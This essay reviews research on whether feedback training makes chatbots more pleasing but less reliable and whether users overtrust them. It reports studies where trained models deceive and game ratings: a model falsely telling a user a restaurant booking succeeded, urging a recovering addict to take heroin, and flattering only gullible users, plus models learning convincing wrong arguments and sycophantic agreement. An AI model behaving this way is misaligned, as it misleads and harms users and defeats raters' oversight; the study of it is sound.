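Fein and colleagues ran a cleaner test than Zhou and colleagues because they kept the answer the same and only added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They tested the same reward model as Zhou and colleagues, along with four newer ones. All five scored a blunt wrong answer above a hedged one more often than not, when the reverse would be better if the aim is to warn the user. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at picking it out by 22.6% on average.

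This bias was fairly easy to correct, unlike the bias towards agreement. Fein and colleagues removed the part of each reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones. The corrected reward models then tended to favour direct wording on questions they could answer and hedged wording on questions they got wrong, and their average score on a general benchmark did not change. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the corrected reward models.

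A language model's confidence shows in its wording and also in the probability it assigns to each possible next piece of text. Before post-training, these probabilities usually match how often the model is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews research which found that post-training makes the match much worse, and that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct. Most users never see the probabilities, but the worse match makes them less useful to a developer who wants to display a warning beside doubtful answers.

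Training can also make a model hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, before and after training on an AI judge's preferences. Afterwards it used "appears to be" about twice as often and "seems to be" about four times as often, probably because the judge favored answers with such phrases. More hedging is useful only if the model hedges the answers that are more likely to be wrong, because users learn nothing from a hedge attached to every answer.

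A better approach is to reward a model for stating confidence that matches how often it is right. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains a model's stated confidence with a reward resembling a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score to someone who states their true chance of being right. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70%, and 0.30 if it states 100%. This method needs questions with checkable answers, so it is harder to apply to personal advice.

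A model's "I'm not sure" can be useful without any introspection behind it, as long as it appears more often when the answer is wrong. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that a model cannot honestly express uncertainty, because it has no capacity for introspection and the phrase only reflects what text is likely. Even if they are right, the phrase can still help readers spot wrong answers.

The evidence on doubt therefore supports the claim that training on human ratings can remove an informative cue, though not an especially creepy one. A chatbot that admits it might be wrong may disappoint its user, but it is easier to predict than one that makes the same mistakes confidently.

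### What a chatbot says about itself

Developers can also train a chatbot to deny or claim that it has feelings. Suppose a company trains all its models to reply "I'm an AI and have no feelings" when someone asks. A model with feelings, if one were possible, would give the same reply as a model without them. The reply is therefore no evidence about whether the chatbot feels anything, and neither is a trained claim of feeling, such as FriendGPT's.

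The denial of feelings may still be true, but the reasons to believe it must come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the model works. A trained statement can pass on what the company knows. The company knows whether its product is a language model and whether it stores conversations, and if the chatbot states these facts, users learn them much as they learn ingredients from a food label. Such statements are as reliable as the company's knowledge and honesty. The company has no comparable knowledge about whether the chatbot has feelings.

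Human ratings can make self-descriptions more accurate where raters know the truth. Cheng and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which someone asks a chatbot how old it is. One model claims to be 30, and the other replies that it is an AI without a physical form. The rater preferred the second reply. Training on choices like this removes a false claim.

Raters are less helpful on disputed questions. In the Meta study, the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena raters favoured answers that agreed with the user's contested claims about the nature of AI, by 11 and 12 percentage points. Training on these ratings alone would tend to produce a chatbot that tells believers it is conscious and sceptics it is not. Community Alignment's ratings would push slightly towards disagreeing with users, which would make the chatbot's description of itself no more informative.

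Training for tone can also, as a side effect, change how a model describes itself. When asked about abortion, the less human-sounding model that Cheng and colleagues trained began its answer with "As a neutral AI, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs". The original model's answer included a disclaimer that it was not a medical professional. The researchers chose the training pairs for tone and did not measure whether the model favoured one side on political questions. Someone could test this by asking it about abortion in many different ways and checking whether its answers favour one side. If they do, users who believe the model's claim to be neutral will be less likely to notice.

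## Whether more pleasing models become less reliable

The fourth premise is that training removes the cues people dislike without repairing the faults behind them. Testing this requires making a model more pleasing and measuring its reliability before and after. Nobody seems to have done this by reducing creepiness itself, but several groups have done so by making a model warmer or training it to win approval.

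### Five models made warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models that already worked as assistants (GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model and a Qwen model) to be warmer. For training data, they took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts the same. The rewritten answers expressed more empathy, used more informal language and validated the user's feelings.

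The researchers put the same questions to the original and warm models and compared how often each was wrong. The questions came from four existing collections, covering trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions, they added a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling or suggested a wrong answer.

| Questions | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
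|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Overall estimate | 7.4 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User defers to the model | 5.2 |

The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task, so these are large increases. On average, the error rate on a task rose by about 60% of its starting value. (The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions, since no collection's average rose by more than 9.)

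In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that it is flat. In a subtler case from an Oxford Internet Institute summary (2026), a warm model was asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack and called coughing an interesting response that sometimes provides relief.

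Warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief, and about 7 points higher when the user stated none. So greater sycophancy accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points.

### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models' answers were somewhat shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the overall effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

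In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models to be cold, using the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. If the conversations or the fine-tuning process had caused the errors, the cold models should have made them too.

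Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. One model's accuracy fell by as much as 14 points when the user stated a false belief.

One possible flaw is that GPT-4o altered some facts while rewriting the answers. The researchers compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals. A random sample of that size would have about a 92% chance of including at least one message with a changed fact if 5% of the rewrites had one, but only about a 64% chance if 2% did. The check could therefore have missed a few altered facts, but they would not easily explain why the warm models did worst with sad users.

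Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned from human writing, in which people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to avoid hurting someone. A model trained to write like a close friend may also start to do this with unwelcome facts. This explanation fits the results for sadness and false beliefs better than the trivia results, because a user who hasn't suggested an answer has no reason to be disappointed by the correct one.

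### How closely this tests the fourth premise

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. Unclear intentions are one of the proposed causes of creepiness, so their study is the closest available test of the premise. They trained models to seem better intentioned while trying to leave the factual content unchanged. If the premise were exactly right, the models would have sounded kinder and made the same mistakes as before. Instead they made more mistakes, which is worse for users than the premise implies.

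But warmth is only a stand-in for reduced creepiness, which the researchers did not measure. Bing's chatbot was effusively warm when it told Kevin Roose that it loved him, and he found that disturbing. Gray and Wegner argue that machines unsettle people when they seem to feel, so the cold models may have been less creepy than the warm ones. If so, the less creepy models were also more accurate, and the experiment would support the rival view.

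The method also differs from training on human ratings. The models learned to imitate only warm answers, whereas raters would sometimes have preferred a blunt correction to a kind mistake. The five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated training. They expect many makers of companion apps to use simple fine-tuning like the study's, so the result may apply more directly to those apps than to leading general assistants.

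### A reply that blames the fine-tuning

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the Oxford study lacked an obvious comparison, a model fine-tuned on the same conversations with the original answers. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and used it to train three models with about 8 billion parameters each. They trained one copy of each model on the original answers and another on warm rewrites.

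They made a second dataset of 4,803 questions resembling those in their tests, with new answers from GPT-4o. They trained one copy of each model on answers that were all warm, and another on answers whose tone depended on the topic, for example direct for mathematics, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over the three models.

| Test | No extra training | Chats, original answers | Chats, warm answers | Test-like questions, all warm | Test-like questions, tone by topic |
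|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | 76 | 69 | 71 | 76 | 74 |
| Trivia | 56 | 49 | 50 | 55 | 56 |
| Medical exam | 64 | 59 | 59 | 64 | 61 |
| Honesty under pressure | 50 | 46 | 55 | 35 | 52 |

Training on the chats lowered the first three scores by 5 to 7 points, whether or not the answers were warm. Training on test-like questions lowered them much less. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop comes mainly from the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests rather than from warmth.

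This explains their own results better than the Oxford ones. The cold models in the Oxford study learned from the same casual conversations as the warm models, and they lost little or no accuracy. Several differences between the studies could account for the disagreement. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, on about ten times as many conversations, and the smallest model in the Oxford study was also the only one whose general ability clearly fell. Shi and colleagues took their unaltered answers from an old version of ChatGPT, so newer models may have been imitating a weaker one. Most of their test questions were multiple-choice or required an exact answer, while the Oxford study let the models reply freely, which leaves more room to soften or evade.

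The last row of the table suggests that warmth is not entirely harmless. It shows how often a model keeps to its stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to contradict them. All three models became less honest by this measure after training on test-like questions with warm answers, while varying the tone by topic left the average about the same. However, the measure is erratic. One model's score rose from 31% to 63% after training on the unaltered chats, though there was no clear reason to expect that training to make it more honest.

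Their sycophancy test can't settle the question either. The three models resisted the user's opinion less than 7% of the time even before the extra training, so making them warmer could hardly have made them more sycophantic.

### Preference training and standard tests

An older experiment, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), trained four models directly on human preferences, using about 100,000 comparisons of answers from Anthropic's dataset. The models had between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. They first learned to imitate the answers people had preferred. The researchers then trained them on the comparisons, one version with a reward model and another without.

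On average, the models became 31% better on a test of machine ethics and 25% worse at picking true answers to questions about common misconceptions. Their agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, and they leaked private information 12% more often. These are relative changes. On the ethics test, for example, the models failed to recognise about 57% of morally wrong actions before training and about 39% afterwards.

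The gain in ethics may reflect a greater readiness to say yes rather than better moral judgment. The researchers asked the models whether various actions were against human morality, and every action in the test was wrong, so "yes" was always correct. They measured stereotyping by asking whether the models agreed with biased statements, where "yes" was always the bad answer. A model that had become readier to say yes would therefore have improved on the first test and got worse on the second. Li and colleagues suspect that sycophancy explains the rise in stereotyping, but they do not apply the same explanation to the ethics result.

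Most of the loss of truthfulness came from the first step, in which the models imitated preferred answers. The loss is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning from ratings, but it shows that preferred answers can be poor training data for accuracy. It also fits the view of Shi and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning on conversations can do damage by itself.

The extra privacy leaks came mainly from the later step. In that test, a user told the model something private, stressed that it was confidential and then asked for it. A model that has learned to follow the latest request will tend to reveal the information. That habit could please users in most conversations and still make the model less trustworthy with private information.

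### More convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether people could still spot a model's mistakes after feedback training. One model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it using reward models based on human judgments. They trained another model to write short programs and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because student programmers in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way.

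Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They didn't know whether the work came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong work approved, before | Wrong work approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
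| Story questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which gave readers a reason to doubt it. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and some cited invented statistics. Wrong programs had usually failed the first test a student wrote, but after training some passed every test the students tried. This is almost exactly what the fourth premise describes, because training removed visible signs of error without correcting the errors.

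This experiment has also drawn the most serious technical criticism. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They found that during reinforcement learning, the program cut each story to roughly a tenth of its usual length. In about 88% of cases, too little text remained to determine the answer. The reward models did not see the story, so they had no way to favour correct answers over plausible ones.

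Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with the full text restored. They also switched to a newer model that could read long passages, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, the model learned little, so most of the gain seems to have come from access to the full story.

The researchers did not repeat the part with human judges. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong, and readers might approve a larger share of its remaining errors. The researchers did not rerun the programming experiment either. About a third of its problem descriptions were also cut short, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

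In a reply printed in a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose. They wanted to imitate the flawed judgment of people who have too little time to check a long article. They also say many companies have to shorten texts during training.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as realistic, which depends on the task. Someone comparing two explanations of a familiar recipe is like the judge who has the story, while someone comparing two legal arguments in an unfamiliar field is more like the judge who has never seen it. The original and corrected experiments suggest that the same kind of training can improve accuracy in the first situation and teach the model to persuade in the second, as we would expect from the covariance formula.

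### Learning whom to flatter

Users who press a thumbs-up button often know even less than paid raters about whether an answer is good. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on such feedback from users simulated by other AI models. The model had already been through safety training and behaved acceptably in nearly all the test conversations. The researchers repeatedly collected conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it to make the best-rated kinds more likely and the worst-rated kinds less likely.

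Within a few rounds the model was encouraging harmful behaviour that the simulated users wanted endorsed. It told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose before an important evening was a great idea. In another setting, it tried to book a restaurant, received an error message that the user could not see, and told the user that the table was reserved. The user was happy with this answer and rated it before anyone arrived at the restaurant.

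The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable to this kind of flattery. The model learned to recognise them from notes about their past conversations and behaved normally with everyone else. In one example, a man called Mateo had shouted at his kitchen staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for admitting the harm and offered to help him with his anger. When they described him as gullible, it replied to the same message by blaming his staff for being weak and telling him to assert his dominance.

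Most people who tried the 2% model would therefore have found it reliable and pleasant, and they would have been right about how it treated them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem either. Whether the model was trustworthy depended on the user, so an average over all users concealed the failures.

Attempts to fix the behaviour sometimes hid it instead. Adding conventional safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another AI judged harmful stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. After a failed attempt to get a film festival pass, for instance, it suggested that watching so many subtitles might be tiring.

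These experiments show what training on user feedback can do, but not how often it does so. The simulated users rewarded bad advice because the researchers designed them to, and a real company would normally combine such ratings with other rewards. The flattering GPT-4o update is a real but milder case, since OpenAI's account does not describe it as singling out a vulnerable minority of users.

### Models that are warm and accurate

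If careless training causes the trade-off, more careful training should avoid it. Shi and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. They first tested three different instructions on GPT-4o-mini. One was a plain instruction that banned emotional language, another was the warmth instruction from the Oxford study, and the third told the model to be warm where appropriate but never at the expense of accuracy.

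With the plain instruction, the model scored 82% on common falsehoods and 73% on trivia. The warmth instruction lowered the trivia score to 62% but left the falsehoods score about the same. When the instruction put accuracy first, the model scored 85% on falsehoods and 73% on trivia. The trivia test required an exact match, so some of the answers the warm model lost points for may have been correct but worded unexpectedly.

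An AI judge also rated how empathetic each version was when answering questions about mental health, on a scale from 1 to 5. The plain version scored 3.7, the fully warm one 4.3 and the accuracy-first one 3.8. The accuracy-first version was slightly warmer than the plain one without losing accuracy on these questions, but it lacked most of the warmth that the stronger instruction added. A small Llama model showed a similar pattern. Its score on common falsehoods fell from 74% to 58% with the warmth instruction and rose to 80% with the accuracy-first one.

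There are exceptions in both directions. The accuracy-first instruction lowered GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score by about 3 points, while the warmth instruction raised the Llama model's score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a long and detailed instruction helped it organise its reasoning. These results make a fixed trade-off between warmth and accuracy unlikely.

Training models to vary their tone by topic helped the Llama model resist sycophancy, but only raised its rate of doing so from about 4% to 10%. It also made the models less empathetic than training them to be warm throughout, and sometimes less than they had been originally. The training questions came from the same collections as many of the tests, or from similar ones, which probably helped preserve the scores. Still, most factual questions do not call for sympathy, so a model loses little by reserving it for people in distress.

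In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mainly to be empathetic, with extra rewards for response quality and suitable length. The model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest, which is the trade-off they were disputing. They tried only one model and one training run, but this method was closer to feedback training than their fine-tuning was. As a next step, they propose rewarding empathy and correctness together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar, along with training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as how a skilled therapist talks to a client.

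Current models still have trouble being both kind and candid. *FIGS* (2026) reports tests of eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in long conversations where the user sometimes deserved validation of their feelings and sometimes needed to hear that they were wrong. With an ordinary instruction, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Seven of the eight withheld validation in at most 5.5% of the conversations that called for it.

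An instruction to prioritise accuracy made all eight assistants less sycophantic, but seven of them failed more often to validate users when they should have, and about half of the new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four of the assistants, adding explicit permission to be warm still left two of them colder than before. The other two did not become colder, so the problem is not inevitable. These tests only covered instructions given to finished models, and a developer who trained a model for both accuracy and warmth might do better.

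### Why the method matters

These experiments count against any general rule about how making a model more pleasing affects its trustworthiness. Trustworthiness fell when Ibrahim and colleagues applied warmth to every answer, and when Williams and colleagues let easily flattered users supply the reward. It stayed about the same in the original experiment by Wen and colleagues, where only the persuasiveness changed. In the corrected version, a reward model based on general preferences made the answers much more accurate once it was given the evidence.

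The fourth premise is therefore true of only some training methods. A method is more likely to preserve accuracy if whoever supplies the reward can check the answer, and if the model learns to be warm only where warmth is useful.

Developers may find it hard to tell which kind of method they have used. The warm models in the Oxford study kept nearly all of their general ability on standard tests but made many more mistakes elsewhere, and the safety training tried by Williams and colleagues improved test scores more than behaviour. A company could learn more by saving a copy of its model just before the training that shapes its personality. It could then ask the saved copy and the finished model the same medical and factual questions, with and without the user expressing sadness or a mistaken belief. None of these studies had access to both versions of a current commercial model.

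## Whether users come to trust too much

A model's mistakes do little harm if its users catch them, so the argument also depends on its fifth premise, that people trust a more pleasing system more than they should. Testing this requires comparing users' trust with the system's reliability, but most studies measure only trust.

### Measuring misplaced trust

Overreliance is following a system's advice when it is wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong answers that users accept. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Researchers need both rates because a user can score zero on one of them by accepting or rejecting everything.

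In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 604 people eight obscure questions with two possible answers each, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with an answer from Theta, a fictitious AI system, and half of these answers were wrong. People agreed with 79.7% of the wrong answers and 70.7% of the right ones, rejecting the other 29.3%. At these rates, they would have answered about 45% of the questions correctly, slightly less than the 50% expected from guessing.

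The difference between the two rates could be chance, though Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have started with mistaken beliefs about some of the questions. This points to a weakness in the measure, which counts people as agreeing even if they would have given the same answer anyway. Someone who ignored Theta and guessed would still agree about half the time. It would be better to ask people for their own answer first, then show them the advice and count how often they switch.

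A third measure sets the change in trust against the change in reliability. If trust means the accuracy that users expect, then

excess trust = expected accuracy − actual accuracy

change in excess trust = change in expected accuracy − change in actual accuracy

Suppose users expect a chatbot to be right 70% of the time when it is right 80% of the time. Its developer makes it more pleasant, and users now expect 78%. Their trust has risen by 8 points, but it is still 2 points too low. If the change also lowered the chatbot's accuracy by 7.4 points, the average loss that Ibrahim and colleagues found in their warm models, the same users would trust it 5.4 points too much. With that loss of accuracy, users whose trust was right to begin with would trust it too much even if their trust did not rise.

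A rise in reported trust does not by itself show whether people trust too much. Most questionnaires ask for trust on a scale such as 1 to 7, and a rating of 5 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 80%. People may also report more trust without acting any differently.

### Eerie robots and what people say about them

The research closest to the question about creepiness concerns robots and animated characters. Of the 53 studies that Alipour and colleagues reviewed, 41 tested whether eeriness affects trust or something close to it, such as willingness to take advice. Thirty-one of these found an effect, which was direct in 17 studies and indirect or dependent on circumstances in 24, with ten studies finding both kinds. The other ten found no effect. The reviewers accepted each study's own interpretation of its results, so these counts don't measure how good the evidence was.

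Some researchers consider Mathur and Reichling's study perhaps the strongest evidence that creepiness directly affects trust. Participants saw a robot's face and chose how much of a virtual $100 to entrust to it. They entrusted less to robots in the uncanny valley, whatever emotion the face showed. But because participants saw only a face, the game cannot show whether they were wrong to withhold money from the uncanny robots or to entrust it to the more likeable ones.

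How much trust a robot loses by looking almost human can depend on its job and on the person's age. Jung and colleagues showed 505 people pictures of robots and found that looking almost human reduced trust less for a tutor than for a hotel receptionist. Tu and colleagues found that younger and middle-aged adults trusted almost human faces less, while people aged 60 and over trusted robots more the more human they looked.

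Dai and MacDorman had 441 people take part in a consultation with a virtual doctor. People found the computer-animated versions of the doctor eerier than a cartoon or a real person, but this did not significantly change whether they intended to follow the medical advice. They were more willing to follow it when the doctor had a friendly and sympathetic manner. This manner made the doctor seem warmer, and people who found the doctor warmer also thought the doctor more competent and were readier to follow the advice. Removing the eeriness would therefore have changed little, while adding warmth could have led people to follow bad advice as well as good.

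Most of these results concern first impressions. In 42 of the 53 studies, people only looked at pictures, videos or transcripts, and 46 studies relied entirely on what people said about their trust or intentions. The other seven looked at behaviour, but none of them used it to measure trust while people were really interacting with a machine.

People can say they trust a machine more without relying on it more. In *More human-likeness, more trust?* (Kulms and Kopp, 2019), people worked towards a shared goal with a partner that appeared as a computer, a virtual character or a human. They reported more trust in the more human-like partners, but how often they took a partner's advice depended only on how good the advice was. With only a questionnaire, Kulms and Kopp might have concluded that a human appearance makes people rely on a machine more.

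The result is reassuring about overreliance, at least where people can tell good advice from bad. In a continuing task with a shared goal, people may notice the consequences of a bad suggestion before they get the next suggestion. But someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together may never find out that its answer was wrong.

### Six minutes with Nadine

People can quickly come to find a machine less creepy when they talk to it. For *Mitigating the Uncanny Valley Effect in Hyper-Realistic Robots*, Kang, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues (2025) connected a lifelike robot called Nadine to a language model and placed it in a lobby at the University of Geneva. Students rated it on sight, talked to it about anything they liked for about six minutes on average, and then rated it again. Average creepiness fell from 3.46 to 2.91 out of 5, and pleasantness rose from 2.90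 to 3.71.

Kang and colleagues credit Nadine's conversational ability, but they had no control group, so simply standing near the robot for six minutes might have had the same effect. In one study that Alipour and colleagues reviewed, people felt less discomfort with a different robot after watching a two-minute recording of it introducing itself. Kang and colleagues also report the number of participants inconsistently. It is 80 in the abstract, 58 in the introduction and 68 in the description of the participants, although the numbers who spoke English and French add up to 80.

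Nadine was the same robot before and after each conversation, so its trustworthiness did not change. Students could still have had good reason to find it less creepy afterwards, if creepiness comes from uncertainty about a threat and they learned that the robot was only there to chat. But they could learn very little from six minutes of small talk about whether Nadine's answers were true, and the researchers measured neither the accuracy of those answers nor the students' trust in them.

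The students also disagreed more about Nadine's creepiness after talking to it. The standard deviation of their ratings, a measure of spread, rose from 0.95 to 1.21. The conversation probably reassured many of them but left others at least as uneasy as before.

### Human names and companion videos

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, which included a test of behaviour. In it, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with versions of GPT-4o, all knowing that they were talking to an AI. The most human-like version had a human name and picture, used emojis and informal language, varied its response speed, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot picture and kept to the facts.

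People rated the first version 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale, but it did not generally raise trust, either as people reported it or as they showed it in a trust game with real incentives. Some designs that increased trust in one country may reduce it in another, though the comparisons between countries were exploratory. According to the paper's abstract, the design reliably made the chatbot seem more human in every country, but the full design's effect on that rating was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

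The human-like version did not seem significantly more intelligent or competent, which may be why people did not generally trust it more. This fits an earlier survey by the same team, in which 1,100 people explained what had made a chatbot seem human or not. They mostly mentioned how the conversation flowed, how well the chatbot understood their point of view and how quickly it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth.

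A company can also make a system seem friendlier by describing it differently. Chen and colleagues showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and showed others no video. In a first study with 470 people, those who saw the companion video attributed more thoughts and feelings to language models but did not trust the models' answers more. Their average trust was 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among people who saw the tool video.

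In the second study, which used Theta's answers, the companion video had no detectable effect on overall reliance. People who saw it agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% to 75.8% in the other groups. People can evidently believe that a machine has a richer mental life without accepting more of its factual claims. The effect might differ for personal advice, where believing that the machine cares about its user is more relevant to deciding whether to listen.

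The machine video made people less likely to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself, for example by saying that divers could visit Port Royal and then that the authorities had banned diving there. People who had seen the video agreed with 57.1% of these inconsistent answers, compared with 62.3% across all four groups, but they accepted consistent answers about as readily as everyone else.

Chen and colleagues think the machine video may help people stay vigilant. That would be useful with a real chatbot, where a contradiction is often a sign of a mistake. But in this experiment, the researchers had made inconsistent answers right exactly as often as consistent ones, so rejecting more of the inconsistent answers did not in itself catch more errors. The result shows that people were more suspicious, but not that their trust was better calibrated.

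### Real competence and displayed competence

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot's warmth affected people's trust less than its competence did, which suggests that people don't trust chatbots mainly for being nice. Of the 115 participants, 58 talked to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. Each of the 58 talked to all nine combinations and rated their trust from 1 to 7.

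| Change from minimal to maximal | Effect of competence | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|
| How competent the chatbot seemed | +2.97 | +0.40 |
| How warm it seemed | +0.86 | +2.83 |
| Trust | +2.31 | +0.60 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the two sets of instructions changed how competent and how warm the chatbot seemed by similar amounts. Warmth also made the chatbot seem more human, while competence had no significant effect on this. So people can find a chatbot friendly and human-like without trusting it much more.

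These results count against the idea that a pleasant manner is enough to fool users. But most of the gain in trust came between minimal and medium competence, where trust rose by 1.97 points, compared with only 0.34 between medium and maximal. The experiment mainly shows that people distrust a chatbot that seems incapable, and most current assistants rarely seem incapable.

It is also unclear whether people were judging real competence. The chatbot's instructions defined competence as a *perceived* ability to achieve goals, associated with intelligence, efficiency, skilfulness and confidence. A model could follow them by giving better answers or just by sounding more confident. Kadambi and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right, and they measured trust with a single question. Zhou and colleagues found that models are badly overconfident when they express certainty, so users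 who mistake confidence for competence will trust many wrong answers.

Whether users can distinguish trustworthy AI from AI that only looks trustworthy seems to depend on the task. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people an English text next to a second text, supposedly produced by translating the first into Chinese and back. One version of the second text was easy to read but left out or simplified much of the original. In the other, a researcher had restored much of what was missing.

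With simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. With passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, whose sentences averaged 72 words, the difference was 0.02 points. Trust in the translation system followed the same pattern. The simplified version of Marcus Aurelius had lost far more of the original than the faithful one. Readers had the original in front of them and could have seen this, but comparing versions of such difficult prose takes a lot of effort.

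The comparison has flaws. Mao and colleagues tested the two versions in separate periods instead of randomly assigning people to them, and the stories differed from the philosophy in length, subject and style as well as difficulty. Some readers may also have wanted an easier text and thought the simplification was good work. Still, the result fits what happens in training, where raters who cannot check an answer end up rewarding it for being convincing.

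Wen and colleagues measured an increase in overreliance directly. After a model was trained on feedback, people approved more of its wrong answers, although its accuracy had hardly changed. The size of the increase may depend on the shortened stories used in some of that training.

### Trusting a flatterer

The best evidence that trust can rise as the quality of advice falls comes from a study of flattery, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed what the poster had done in 51% of cases on average.

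Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either sided with them or did not. The table shows how much the flattering version changed people's ratings on seven-point scales, compared with the critical one.

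| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

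When people discussed their own conflicts with the AI, flattery raised their belief that they were in the right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. In the first and third experiments, flattery raised trust in the AI's ability by 6% to 8% and in its integrity by 6% to 9%, and raised the likelihood of returning to it by 13%. These gains are modest, but a better-calibrated user would have trusted the flattering model less.

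The critical replies may have been wrong. The forum's verdicts reflect its users' norms, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used other people's judgments as the standard. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, and some participants who were told they were right may have been.

Participants had little reason to trust the chatbot's verdict, because it would have taken their side whether or not they deserved it. Yet they often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Those who saw the chatbot as more objective were more strongly influenced by flattery.

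People trusted the flattering adviser more than the critical one. The experiments had no neutral adviser, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild agreement, so we can't tell how much flattery raised trust and how much criticism lowered it.

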